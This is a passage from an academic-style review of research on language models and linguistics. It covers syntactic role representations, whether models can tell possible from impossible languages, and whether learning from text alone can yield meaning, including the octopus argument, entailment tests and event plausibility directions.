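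The result was less clear for adjectives moved towards the front in sentences with relative clauses. For these sentences in the present-tense task, exchanged edits worked 39% and 61% of the time, compared with 98% and 100% for the right edits. Still, the exchanged edits did worse in all eight comparisons. These results are better evidence for syntactic roles than the small difference in fit, and they suggest that GPT-OSS's vectors combine grammar with some linear order.

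### Pairs the formula has never seen

The formula could have succeeded by using a separate vector for every combination of word and role, the wasteful solution that tensor products are meant to avoid. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations when fitting it. For example, the fitting data might include "scientist" in other roles but never as the subject. The formula can then produce the right vector for "scientist" as subject only if the model combines words and roles in a regular way.

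They compared the results with a strong baseline, a guesser who knows the words and the empty places but not which word goes where. If a sentence contains three unseen pairs, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to arrange the words, so the guesser is right one time in six. For *n* unseen pairs, the chance is 1/*n*!.

The formula did far better than this in the middle layers of all seven models, and in every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic. In preliminary tests with two unseen pairs, where guessing gives 50%, it scored 100% on the three language tasks and 43% on arithmetic. To check the logic, the researchers built artificial networks. The formula generalised well when the network had regular binding, and failed completely when every word–role pair had its own random vector.

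For the full-stop vectors, this success depended on a penalty that discouraged the formula from using more dimensions than it needed. On the three models the researchers used to tune the penalty, accuracy with five unseen pairs was zero without it and 86% to 90% with it. The penalty can't create regularity that the model lacks, but the result shows that a good fit alone is little evidence of how the formula achieves it.

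The language models had presumably seen words like "scientist" as subjects many times during their own training, since only the formula lacked those examples. The test therefore doesn't show that a model can use a word in a role it has never seen that word play. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim and Linzen in which networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. Training might make vectors regular only for combinations that occur in the text.

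The syntactic roles also capture only part of a tree's structure. A role such as "adjective of the object" describes a position in the tree, but the formula gives each position its own vector instead of building it from smaller parts. Smolensky's method allows roles within roles, which would come closer to phrases within phrases, but this study did not test them.

McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks contain symbolic structure only approximately. As support, they cite that the networks responded correctly to an average of 90.3% of edits, while a true symbol system would respond correctly every time. Some of the failures may instead come from the formula, since the researchers had to guess the roles and used the same ones for all 25 layers.

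### Linear sequences in people

Linguists have mostly assumed that people represent sentences as phrases within phrases. Yngwie Nielsen of Aarhus University and Morten Christiansen of Cornell argue that people also rely on linear sequences of word types. These sequences can cut across phrases, as "can I have a" does. *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?* (Nielsen and Christiansen, 2023) presents evidence from priming, the tendency to process something faster after encountering something similar.

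Forty students decided whether strings of three words could be part of an English sentence. On average, they responded to "of the best" 32 milliseconds faster after a string with the same word types, such as "in a short" (preposition, determiner, adjective), than after one like "and I must". In a second experiment, 57 students responded 31 milliseconds faster after a string with the same word types than after an unrelated string, though the statistical interval just included zero. They responded 58 milliseconds faster than after a string with the same word types in reverse order. The effect therefore depends partly on the order of the word types.

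SciTechDaily's *Have We Been Wrong About Language for 70 Years?* (2026) reports that their January 2026 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* found such priming in an eye-tracking study and in telephone conversations. Christiansen suggests there that a flatter structure might be enough to explain how people use language in general. That goes well beyond the experiments, because priming by linear sequences shows that people represent those sequences but doesn't show that they lack trees. In an interview on the Because Language podcast episode *Are Trees Real?*, he says linguists should keep trees as descriptions but reconsider whether people have them in their heads.

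Trees might even explain some of the priming. "In a short" and "of the best" can both begin a prepositional phrase that still needs a noun, so people may have compared two unfinished phrases. Nielsen and Christiansen recognised this possibility in 2023. When they analysed telephone conversations, they left out repetitions that priming of neighbouring phrases could explain, and still found an effect.

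There is also direct evidence that people use hierarchy to interpret phrases. In *Hierarchy in language interpretation*, Coopmans, De Hoop and colleagues (2022) found that people interpret phrases such as "second blue ball" hierarchically: they apply "second" to "blue ball", so they count only the blue balls. On a flat reading, the phrase would mean a ball that is blue and also second in the row.

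People and GPT-OSS both seem to use linear information alongside grammar, but of different kinds. The linear roles that fitted the full stop's vector are based on a word's distance from both ends of the sentence. Nielsen and Christiansen's sequences are short patterns of word types, such as "preposition, determiner, adjective", that can occur anywhere in a sentence. The closest comparison in McCoy and colleagues' study used lists of nouns and defined each noun's role by the word before it. Those roles fitted worse than linear position, but lists containing only nouns can't be used to tell whether a model stores patterns of word types.

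## Whether models can tell possible from impossible human languages

No known human language puts its singular or plural marker exactly four words after the verb. Chomsky and many other linguists think this is because children can't naturally acquire a rule that counts words, which makes a language with such a rule humanly impossible. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". The objection, as Quanta Magazine (2025) explains it, is that language models learn too well. If a learner acquires both kinds of language equally easily, it can't explain why people speak only one kind.

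*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) concludes that models reveal nothing about how children acquire language. When Chomsky's article appeared, there was little experimental evidence about models. The article linked to a single experiment, from 2020, in which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers found that recurrent networks learned subject–verb agreement well even in partly reversed English.

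### Twelve altered versions of English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on a transformer in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They rewrote the BabyLM text in 12 ways and trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on each, with five random seeds. The table shows what the main changes do to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into the tokens "books", "he" and "lf".

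| Version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | New random order for every sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Fixed shuffle | One arbitrary order for each sentence length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | One fixed order within each group of three tokens (or five, or ten) | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Even–odd | Every second token, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
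| Partial reversal | Everything after a randomly placed R runs backwards | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | The whole sentence runs backwards, including the R | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Token hop | S (singular) or P (plural) four tokens after the verb | He clean his very messy books S he lf . |
| Word hop | S or P four words after the verb | He clean his very messy bookshelf S . |

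The control was ordinary English for the shuffles, English with the R added for the reversals, and English with the marker right after the verb for the hops ("He clean S his very messy bookshelf").

Kallini and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. A model with a perplexity of 16 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The random shuffle had the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity. The reversals were much closer to their control, and the hop versions hardly differed from theirs. In all three sets of languages, the control had the lowest perplexity.

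Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so one misplaced marker in a sentence barely changes it. For the hop versions, Kallini and colleagues therefore also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. GPT-2 predicted the marker best right after the verb, less well four tokens later and worst four words later. This clear preference for the natural rule hardly showed in the average perplexity.

They attribute the results as a whole to information locality, the tendency in human languages for words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling a sentence separates these words, and shuffling within larger groups can move them further apart.

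### Counting words or finding phrases

In *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones* (Hunter, 2025), the linguist Tim Hunter objects that the hop experiment made the wrong comparison. He starts with English questions. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, a speaker moves the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", the sixth word moves, and in "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", it is the eighth, not the earlier "will". The word that moves is always the auxiliary verb of the main clause, so a rule based on phrases always finds it, while no rule that counts words can.

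Linguists find it striking that languages link distant words by phrase structure and never by counting. The hop experiment instead compared word hop, which puts a marker four words from the verb, with a version that puts the marker right next to the verb. Both versions keep all the phrase-based rules of English, and word hop adds a counting rule. The counting may explain why word hop was harder for GPT-2, but so could the distance or the additional rule.

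Hunter proposes comparing word hop with a language that puts the marker at the end of the verb's object:

| Marker placed by counting | Marker placed by phrase |
|---|---|
| She paint the old garden fence S | She paint the old garden fence S |
| She paint the fence with care S | She paint the fence S with care |
| She paint it with a small S blue brush | She paint it S with a small blue brush |
| She paint the fence that is S broken | She paint the fence that is broken S |

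The marker can now be far from the verb in both languages. Hunter admits that such a language is hard to construct, because linguists disagree about the structure of phrases like "look up the number". A different measure would not solve the problem he identified, which affects the marker's surprisal as much as it affects perplexity. None of the later experiments described below used his pairs.

### Fifty-four comparisons in nine languages

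Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, tested whether the preference for real languages extends beyond English. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text in Danish, English, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, and on six altered versions of each. For each pair of real and altered languages, they averaged the difference in perplexity over all of training. The real language had the lower average perplexity in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

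The alterations differed greatly in how often they made a language harder. Swapping neighbouring words did so for eight of the nine languages. Complete reversal and "switch", which exchanges the first and third words of a sentence, each did so for only two. The other three alterations together made the language harder in 16 of 27 cases.

Complete reversal keeps every phrase together and every pair of words the same distance apart, so a learner that prefers phrases, or prefers related words to be close together, would have little reason to find it difficult. "Switch" leaves most of a long sentence unchanged, so it can have only a small effect on average perplexity. Many pairs of learning curves were almost identical, and counting which one is lower treats a tiny difference the same as a large one.

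Averaging perplexity over the whole of training may also affect the outcome, because perplexity is highest at the start and so the early stages get the most weight. Ziv and colleagues also seem to have trained each model only once, since they report about one hour per run and 81 hours for 81 datasets. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell a small preference from chance. They acknowledge that their results could differ from those of Kallini and colleagues because they used different settings, such as how they split text into tokens. But they argue that a measure of what is humanly possible shouldn't depend on such details.

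Perplexity also varied more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian had higher perplexity than every altered version of the other seven languages. However, perplexity also depends on how much information each word of a language carries and on what its Wikipedia covers, so this finding is weak evidence about which languages a learner prefers.

### Noise and complexity

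Bowers and Mitchell returned to the debate with *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025). They point out that the version GPT-2 learned least well in the 2024 experiment was the random shuffle, which has no word order to learn. The fixed shuffle has a different arbitrary order for every sentence length, so it amounts to many random languages at once, which any theory would predict to be hard to learn. GPT-2 learned several of the other versions almost as easily as English.

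Randomly shuffling ten different tokens can add up to log₂ 10!, or about 22 bits, to the surprisal of a sentence. No learner can avoid this loss, so higher perplexity on shuffled text doesn't show that a model prefers human languages. In the other versions, anyone who knows the rule can recover the English sentence, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on them as on their controls. Any gap must therefore come from how GPT-2 learns.

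The objection also doesn't explain why the even–odd version was harder for GPT-2 than English, since that version applies one simple rule to sentences of any length. Information locality explains the difficulty better than complexity does, because the rule separates neighbouring words.

Bowers and Mitchell also argue that a model's success in learning an impossible language is stronger evidence than its failure. According to the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning, a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so models should be expected to find some languages hard. But a single impossible language that they learn easily is enough to show that they lack human limits. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that a model can be informative without learning only possible languages, since its biases may suit human language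 and also be useful for other tasks. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a model that learns a counting rule easily is an incomplete account of human limits but may still help explain why related words tend to be close together.

### Impossible sentences and human memory

Leivada and colleagues compared "water cold" with "cold laptops" by measuring sentence probabilities in models that had already been trained. By this measure, ungrammatical sentences were no more surprising than odd ones. The study did not test how easily a model learns a new language, and a trained model can give a sentence low probability even if a language with that word order would be easy for it to learn. "A glass of water cold" is bad English, but French normally puts "cold" after "water", so a language with that order is clearly possible. The finding therefore has little bearing on Chomsky's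 claim about learning.

Leivada and colleagues also question whether shuffled languages should be hard for models. The usual explanation for information locality in human languages is that people quickly forget earlier words, whereas a transformer can still use them. They suggest that models may do badly on shuffled text simply because it doesn't resemble their training text. This could be true of a model trained on ordinary English and then tested on shuffled English, but it can't explain the 2024 results, because those models started from random weights and were trained only on the altered text.

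Kallini and Potts, who both worked on the 2024 experiment, propose limiting a model's memory and testing whether this strengthens its preference for human languages (*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, 2025). The test is part of a longer cycle: collect examples of possible and impossible languages, train models on matched pairs, work out which biases explain the results, and redesign the models to separate the pairs better. They report no new measurements and regard learning as a matter of degree.

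Kallini and Potts hope that such models could eventually help researchers decide whether an unfamiliar language is possible. This could be circular, because researchers would be redesigning the models until their results matched a list that linguists drew up. The models' classifications would be stronger evidence if they also predicted how well people learn languages that were not on the list.

### Small experiments and larger models

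Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2 with LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. One of their languages was reversed English, and in the other, "NOT" came at the start of sentences with an even number of words and at the end of sentences with an odd number. They measured loss (the average surprisal in natural-log units) and perplexity.

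On 10,000 simple sentences, GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 for English, 1.63 for the odd–even rule and 1.81 for reversed English. On BabyLM text, the difference between English and the odd–even rule almost disappeared. English had the lower minimum loss (2.20 against 2.27), but the odd–even rule had the lower final loss (2.73 against 2.81). Reversed English was still clearly harder, with a final loss of 3.54. The LSTMs showed little difference between the languages.

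Wang and Ma trained each model only once, as they stress, so the small differences mean little. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so reporting both adds no independent evidence, but it makes the gap look larger. The final loss is 26% higher for reversed English than for English, and the corresponding perplexity is about 107% higher. For reasons that are unclear, their result for reversal also conflicts with those of Kallini and Ziv, who found reversed English about as easy as the control or easier.

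*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on the altered languages from 2024. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each altered language than on its matching control.

| Version | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Even–odd | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
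| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Word hop | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |

They conclude that large models rely less on grammar and more on meaning, so they can master an impossible language as long as its sentences keep their meaning. This conclusion is closer to Chomsky's position than the 2024 results were. The gap for word hop, the version most relevant to the debate, almost disappears in the largest model.

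But Llama and Qwen had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they saw the altered languages. They could use what they had learned about English and learn only how to undo the change. The experiment therefore measures how well a model adapts to an altered version of a language it has already learned. This differs from how a child acquires a first language. Model size also explains less than it appears to in the table. Within the Qwen family, increasing the size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters lowered the even–odd gap only from 13.3% to 10.1%. The larger differences are between families, which also differ in design and training text.

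### What people can learn

Nobody can raise a child on an impossible language, so the claim that children can't learn counting rules rests mainly on the absence of such rules from known languages. That absence is strong evidence that something prevents these rules, but it doesn't show what. Memory limits or the needs of communication could keep a rule out of every language even if a child could learn it. Migration and contact between peoples have also influenced which languages survive.

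Few studies have tested people directly. Chemla and Nefdt's *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes one of the earliest, a study of Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages. Researchers taught him Berber and Epun, an invented language with supposedly impossible rules. *Language Re-generation* (2026) objects that a study of one person is limited evidence, and that the boundary between possible and impossible languages is poorly defined. Chemla and Nefdt mention a weaker version of the claim, that people have a strong bias against such languages but may still be able to learn them.

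The best-known evidence comes from brain scans. In *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003) taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese, along with made-up "unreal" rules for the same languages. Some of the unreal rules depended on counting words. Broca's area responded differently to the two kinds of rule. Bolhuis and colleagues take this, together with a similar study of an invented language, as evidence that the brain distinguishes possible languages from impossible ones.

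However, Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned the unreal Italian rules about as accurately and quickly as the real ones. By learning speed, the measure used for models, these people would also have failed to tell possible languages from impossible ones. Hunter would answer that adults can use other mental abilities to work out a simple artificial rule, as they would a puzzle. That is reasonable, but it means that human success at a task doesn't show which abilities people used, and the same caution should apply to models.

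The scans don't show which abilities the volunteers used. *Advancing Our Understanding of the Link between Statistical Learning and Language Acquisition* reviews studies in which Broca's area was also involved in learning artificial grammars and sequences of movements, so activity there doesn't reliably indicate that someone is using an ability specific to language. The difference the scans showed between real and unreal rules still needs explaining, but there is more than one possible explanation.

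The closest equivalent for models is an activation-patching experiment on the hop versions, in which Kallini and colleagues copied vectors from sentences with plural subjects into matching singular ones. Information about number followed the same path whether the marker came next to the verb, four tokens later or four words later. It stayed at the subject until about the third layer, then moved to the last token before the marker. Unlike the volunteers' brains, GPT-2 showed no sign of handling the natural and unnatural rules differently. But the experiment tracked only whether the subject was singular or plural, not how GPT-2 worked out where to put the marker, which is the part that requires counting.

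### A fair test

A better experiment would train models from random weights on Hunter's two languages, using the same underlying text and about the same average distance between verb and marker. It would need several runs for each language, and starting texts other than English. Afterwards, every model would choose between the same two sentences:

- She paint it S with a small blue brush.
- She paint it with a small S blue brush.

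The first is correct in the language that uses phrases, and the second in the language that counts words. The comparison depends directly on where the marker goes. The marker's surprisal alone would be a less fair measure, because a learner that counts correctly can always predict when the marker is due, but the end of an object is often hard to predict. After "She paint the fence", for example, the sentence might go on with "that is broken".

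People would have to learn the same two languages and take the same test. Adults already speak a language, so the experiment should also include models that have first trained on ordinary text. If both people and models had more trouble with counting than with using phrases, that would support the idea that they share a bias. If only people did, Chomsky's charge would be much stronger. But Musso's volunteers learned the unreal rules about as well as the real ones, so people might learn both languages equally well. In that case, a model that had more trouble with counting would be less like them.

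## Whether knowledge of grammar brings knowledge of meaning

"The laptop bought the teacher" is grammatical, but a reader has to know what laptops and teachers are to see that it describes something impossible. A model could do well on nearly all the grammar tests so far without knowing that.

### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) defines formal competence as the ability to produce and understand well-formed sentences, which includes knowing vocabulary, the rules of grammar and their many idiomatic exceptions. Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, for example to reason, make a request or flatter someone. It also depends on abilities that aren't specific to language: formal reasoning, knowledge of the world, tracking a situation as a story unfolds, and working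 out what other people think and want.

The distinction comes from research on the brain. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences don't respond when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people who have lost almost all their language through brain damage can still play chess, compose music and do sums.

Mahowald and colleagues warn against two fallacies that come from treating language and thought as the same thing. The first is to assume that a system that writes well must also think well. This mistake is natural because, until recently, only people wrote fluent prose. The second is to assume that a system that thinks badly must be a bad model of language. For instance, GPT-3's trouble with multiplication is not evidence that it has learned grammar badly.

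Their examples of functional failure come from models up to GPT-4. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but did badly with three-digit ones. Some models followed "Arthur doesn't own a dog" with "The dog is brown." Others seemed to understand that a person who hadn't seen an object being moved would look for it in the old place. When the story added that someone had told the person about the move, these models scored below chance.

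The arithmetic examples are obsolete, since the models of 2026 solve research problems in mathematics. Models still invent facts, which is another failure on the list. The examples of the dog and the moved object are poor evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

This progress doesn't refute the main claim that predicting the next word gives a model formal but not functional competence. Commercial models are also trained further after learning to predict text, and many can run programs. Mahowald and colleagues already credited such additions with much of the improvement in functional competence. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show how much of a model's ability comes from prediction.

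Some knowledge of meaning is hard to classify as either knowledge of language or knowledge of the world. Knowing that a cat is an animal is knowing a fact about cats, but it is also part of knowing the English word "cat". We therefore can't use this distinction to determine how much meaning a model could learn from text alone.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

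The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can reply convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

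1. Meaning is the link between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open.
2. A system that learns only from text encounters expressions, but never the intentions and things at the other end of the link.
3. No system can learn such a link from one end alone.
4. So a system that learns only from text can't learn meaning.

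The first premise depends partly on how meaning is defined. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential meaning, the relations between expressions, from referential meaning, which relates expressions to the world. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle is knowledge of inferential meaning. A model might learn inferential meaning even if Bender and Koller are right about referential meaning. They accept that models learn something like this but call it an incomplete reflection of meaning.

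The second premise is true of the octopus but not of most current commercial models, which also learn from images and from people's reactions to their answers. Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning. Plain text can contain some data of this kind too. For example, collections of computer code include unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the outputs it should give. Bender and Koller grant that a system could learn what programs do from these tests, but only if its designers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems unnecessary, because learning what a program does would already help a model predict the expected output.

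*To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) points out that the bear story illustrates what the octopus lacks and was never meant as a diagnostic test, though people have often used it as one. GPT-2 answered a version of A's plea with "You're not going to get away with this!" That answer proves little, because GPT-2 was trained to continue web pages plausibly, and a plausible continuation needn't be helpful. GPT-3 later gave reasonable-sounding advice, though only after the blogger Gwern Branwen had worked on the prompt. This proves little too, because GPT-3 may have partly reproduced official advice about bears.

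Michael also notes that Bender and Koller's prediction is weak. They hold that a text-only system would fail some sufficiently sensitive test, but they don't specify which one. Passing any number of tests can't refute this prediction, so most of the debate has been about the third premise.

### Traces of speakers in text

One reply is that text contains traces of the things it is about, because people don't write at random. Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that centuries of writing, experiment and research have put an enormous amount of knowledge into text, and that anyone can use this knowledge to learn more about things without direct contact with them. Historians, for example, know a great deal about Napoleon without having met him.

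But historians could already speak a language, and they learned many of its words from things they could see and touch, whereas the octopus starts with no words. The reply shows that a learner doesn't need contact with everything it reads about, but it doesn't show that a learner could manage with no contact at all.

Bender and Koller describe A and B's messages as a projection of what they intend. Sutskever used the same word for text in general when he argued that good prediction requires understanding. The two sides disagree about whether a learner can work back from the projection to its source.

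Translation offers some evidence that knowledge of grammar can bring some knowledge of meaning. Søgaard cites experiments in which researchers derived word vectors for two languages from separate texts. The two sets of vectors were arranged so similarly that a program could match words across the languages without a dictionary, presumably because speakers of both languages talk about much the same world. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection. They wrote that if translation of this kind became as accurate as translation learned from paired texts, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

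### Reference through a community

Another reply is that words can refer to things even if the system using them hasn't worked out the connection. Someone who knows nothing about Ragnar but overhears his name can still ask who he was, and the question is about the right man. On a well-known philosophical view, the name refers to him because a chain of speakers leads back to the people who first called him that. Søgaard lists Mandelkern and Linzen, and Cappelen and Dever, among those who extend this idea to language models, so that a model's "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because the model got the word from people who used it for him.

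If this is right, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. But the same word in an n-gram table built from those messages would refer to coconuts too, because it came from the same speakers, and nobody thinks that a table of counts understands the word. Reference of this kind is therefore not evidence of understanding, and it wouldn't enable the octopus to tell someone how to fight off a bear.

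Søgaard also discusses whether the view is too permissive, and prefers to combine it with internal structure. On his account, proper names get their reference mainly through chains of speakers, while colour words get theirs through the way a model arranges colours in relation to one another. He rejects a narrower view on which chatbots can refer but base models can't, because only chatbots have learned from people's feedback. Feedback would leave an already perfect base model unchanged, so the narrower view would imply that only one of two identical models could refer to anything.

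### Two cats and a cat

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that, under certain assumptions, text contains exact traces of entailment, a relation between the meanings of sentences. A sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* if *y* is true in every situation where *x* is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but not the other way round.

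The proof assumes speakers who say what they believe, try to be informative and avoid unnecessary effort, as the philosopher Paul Grice described. After "I have two cats", such speakers have almost no reason to add "I have a cat", because it conveys nothing new. They have equally little reason to say "I have a cat" twice. The test compares these two kinds of redundancy:

$$\text{score}(x,y)=\log\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}-\log\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

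Here $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text starts with *x* followed by *y*, and $p(x\,\text{end})$ is the probability that it consists of *x* alone. If *x* entails *y*, the score is zero. The table shows the calculation for the cat sentences in both directions, using invented probabilities.

| | *x* = two cats, *y* = a cat | *x* = a cat, *y* = two cats |
|---|---|---|
| After *x*, the speaker says *y* | 0.001 | 0.02 |
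| After *x*, the speaker stops | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| First ratio | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| After *y*, the speaker repeats *y* | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| After *y*, the speaker stops | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second ratio | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Score | log 1 = 0 | log 10 ≈ 2.3 |

A learner that had only these probabilities and had never seen a cat could tell which sentence entails the other. If entailment counts as meaning, this is a counterexample to the third premise. Bender and Koller would say it doesn't count, because entailment relates sentences only to each other.

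The result also requires perfect probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated how much text would be needed to approximate them well enough by counting how often sentences occur. For four-word sentences, it would take about 10 billion sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training text. For ten-word sentences, it would take ten million times as much. A neural network might need far less text because it can generalise, but the researchers doubted that the test would work on one. The test depends on the probability of saying the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that training does little to make a network's estimate of its probability accurate.

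### A test that ran backwards

Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* They used large collections of sentence pairs labeled for entailment. The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better tended to separate the pairs better.

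But entailed sentences had higher scores than the others, the opposite of what the theory predicts, which means that the models gave them higher probabilities than the theory allows. This is probably because real people are more redundant than Grice's ideal speakers. By a cautious estimate, fewer than one in 20,000 of an ideal speaker's sentences would follow from what the speaker had just said. Merrill and colleagues found about one such sentence in 400 in Wikipedia and one in 50 in a collection of news. Many were conclusions or summaries, and others repeated a point for emphasis. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained that a beer had come with a lemon in it, then added that it was a lemon and not an orange.

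The reversal didn't appear in every kind of sentence. Sentences with "and" and "or" followed the original theory, and sentences with numbers, like the ones about cats, mostly did too. Merrill and colleagues suggest that people state a conclusion after explaining it because the explanation makes the conclusion easier to take in. This could explain the reversal but not the exceptions. Before using the test on a new kind of sentence, a researcher would have to find out whether the test is reversed for it.

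Word overlap might also explain part of the result. An entailed sentence often repeats words from the one before, which would make it more likely regardless of its meaning. The researchers' baseline didn't control for this, only for sentence length. However, the reversed test also worked for "all" and "some", where entailed and non-entailed pairs presumably have about the same number of words in common. Real models' probabilities seem to carry some information about entailment, but much less clearly than one might expect from the proof.

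### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models distinguish between probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, cooling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable. This test comes closer to measuring knowledge of the world than tests of entailment do.

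Sentence probability does not reliably distinguish impossible sentences from unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, by Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, found that under some conditions every model tested did worse than chance at giving the impossible sentence the lower probability. The models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than a sentence that was merely unlikely, probably because "brake" is closely associated with "car".

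Lepori and colleagues therefore looked at the models' internal vectors. They took pairs of sentences that differed only in the kind of event and saved the vector of the final full stop in each. Then they averaged the differences:

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right)$$

For the direction that separates probable from impossible events, $r_i^{+}$ is the vector of the probable sentence in pair *i* and $r_i^{-}$ is the vector of the impossible one. To identify the probable sentence in a new pair, the method picks the one whose vector extends further along $\bar v$. Choosing between the two sentences at random would be right half the time.

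The directions came from sentences about events such as baking a cake inside a freezer (impossible) or inside a sigh (inconceivable). The researchers then tested the directions on other collections of sentences, with events such as being born with wings or a laptop buying a teacher. In the five models with 2 billion or more parameters, the directions were on average at least as accurate as sentence probability for every pair of categories. They also worked on "The scientific research was funded by the microscope", where word association made sentence probability misleading. The results were mixed in smaller models.

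According to Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), the directions were right about 85% of the time even for the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events. The distinction between improbable and impossible events was also the last to appear, both during training and as models got larger. Models could tell inconceivable events from the rest much earlier. Young children also have trouble telling the improbable from the impossible.

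"The laptop bought the teacher" contains the same words as "The teacher bought the laptop", so the full stop's vector must contain information about which word has which role, or something computed from that information.

People don't always agree on what is possible, and the directions reflected this too. Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence extended along three of the directions and fitted a simple statistical formula to predict people's answers from these three numbers. They then tested the formula on sentences left out of the fit. The examples below use vectors from Gemma 2 9B and show the share of people who called an event possible and two predictions of that share.

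| Someone is about to … | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The formula was fitted to people's answers about other sentences, so these percentages aren't Gemma's own estimates. Still, three numbers from Gemma's vectors were enough to separate cleaning a road from cleaning a cloud, while Gemma's sentence probabilities barely separated them.

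There is less evidence that models use the directions. When Lepori and colleagues added the direction for impossible events to Gemma 2 2B's vectors, its suggestions for "Someone fed the child with a" changed from a spoon or a bottle of milk to a new song or a video game. But when they steered Llama 3.2 3B towards inconceivable events, it still suggested a bat or a hammer for hitting a ball. They call this evidence preliminary.

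The results count against a strong reading of the octopus argument. An octopus with such directions might know that a stick, unlike a sigh, can hurt a bear. But Bender and Koller would point out that it still couldn't pick a stick out of a pile of driftwood.

### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a model understands with three grades of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects many different descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it also connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if a single mechanism accounts for many facts, so that the model doesn't need to memorise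 each one. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* illustrates a similar difference with astronomy, where Kepler could predict planets' orbits, while Newton's laws explain why such predictions work.

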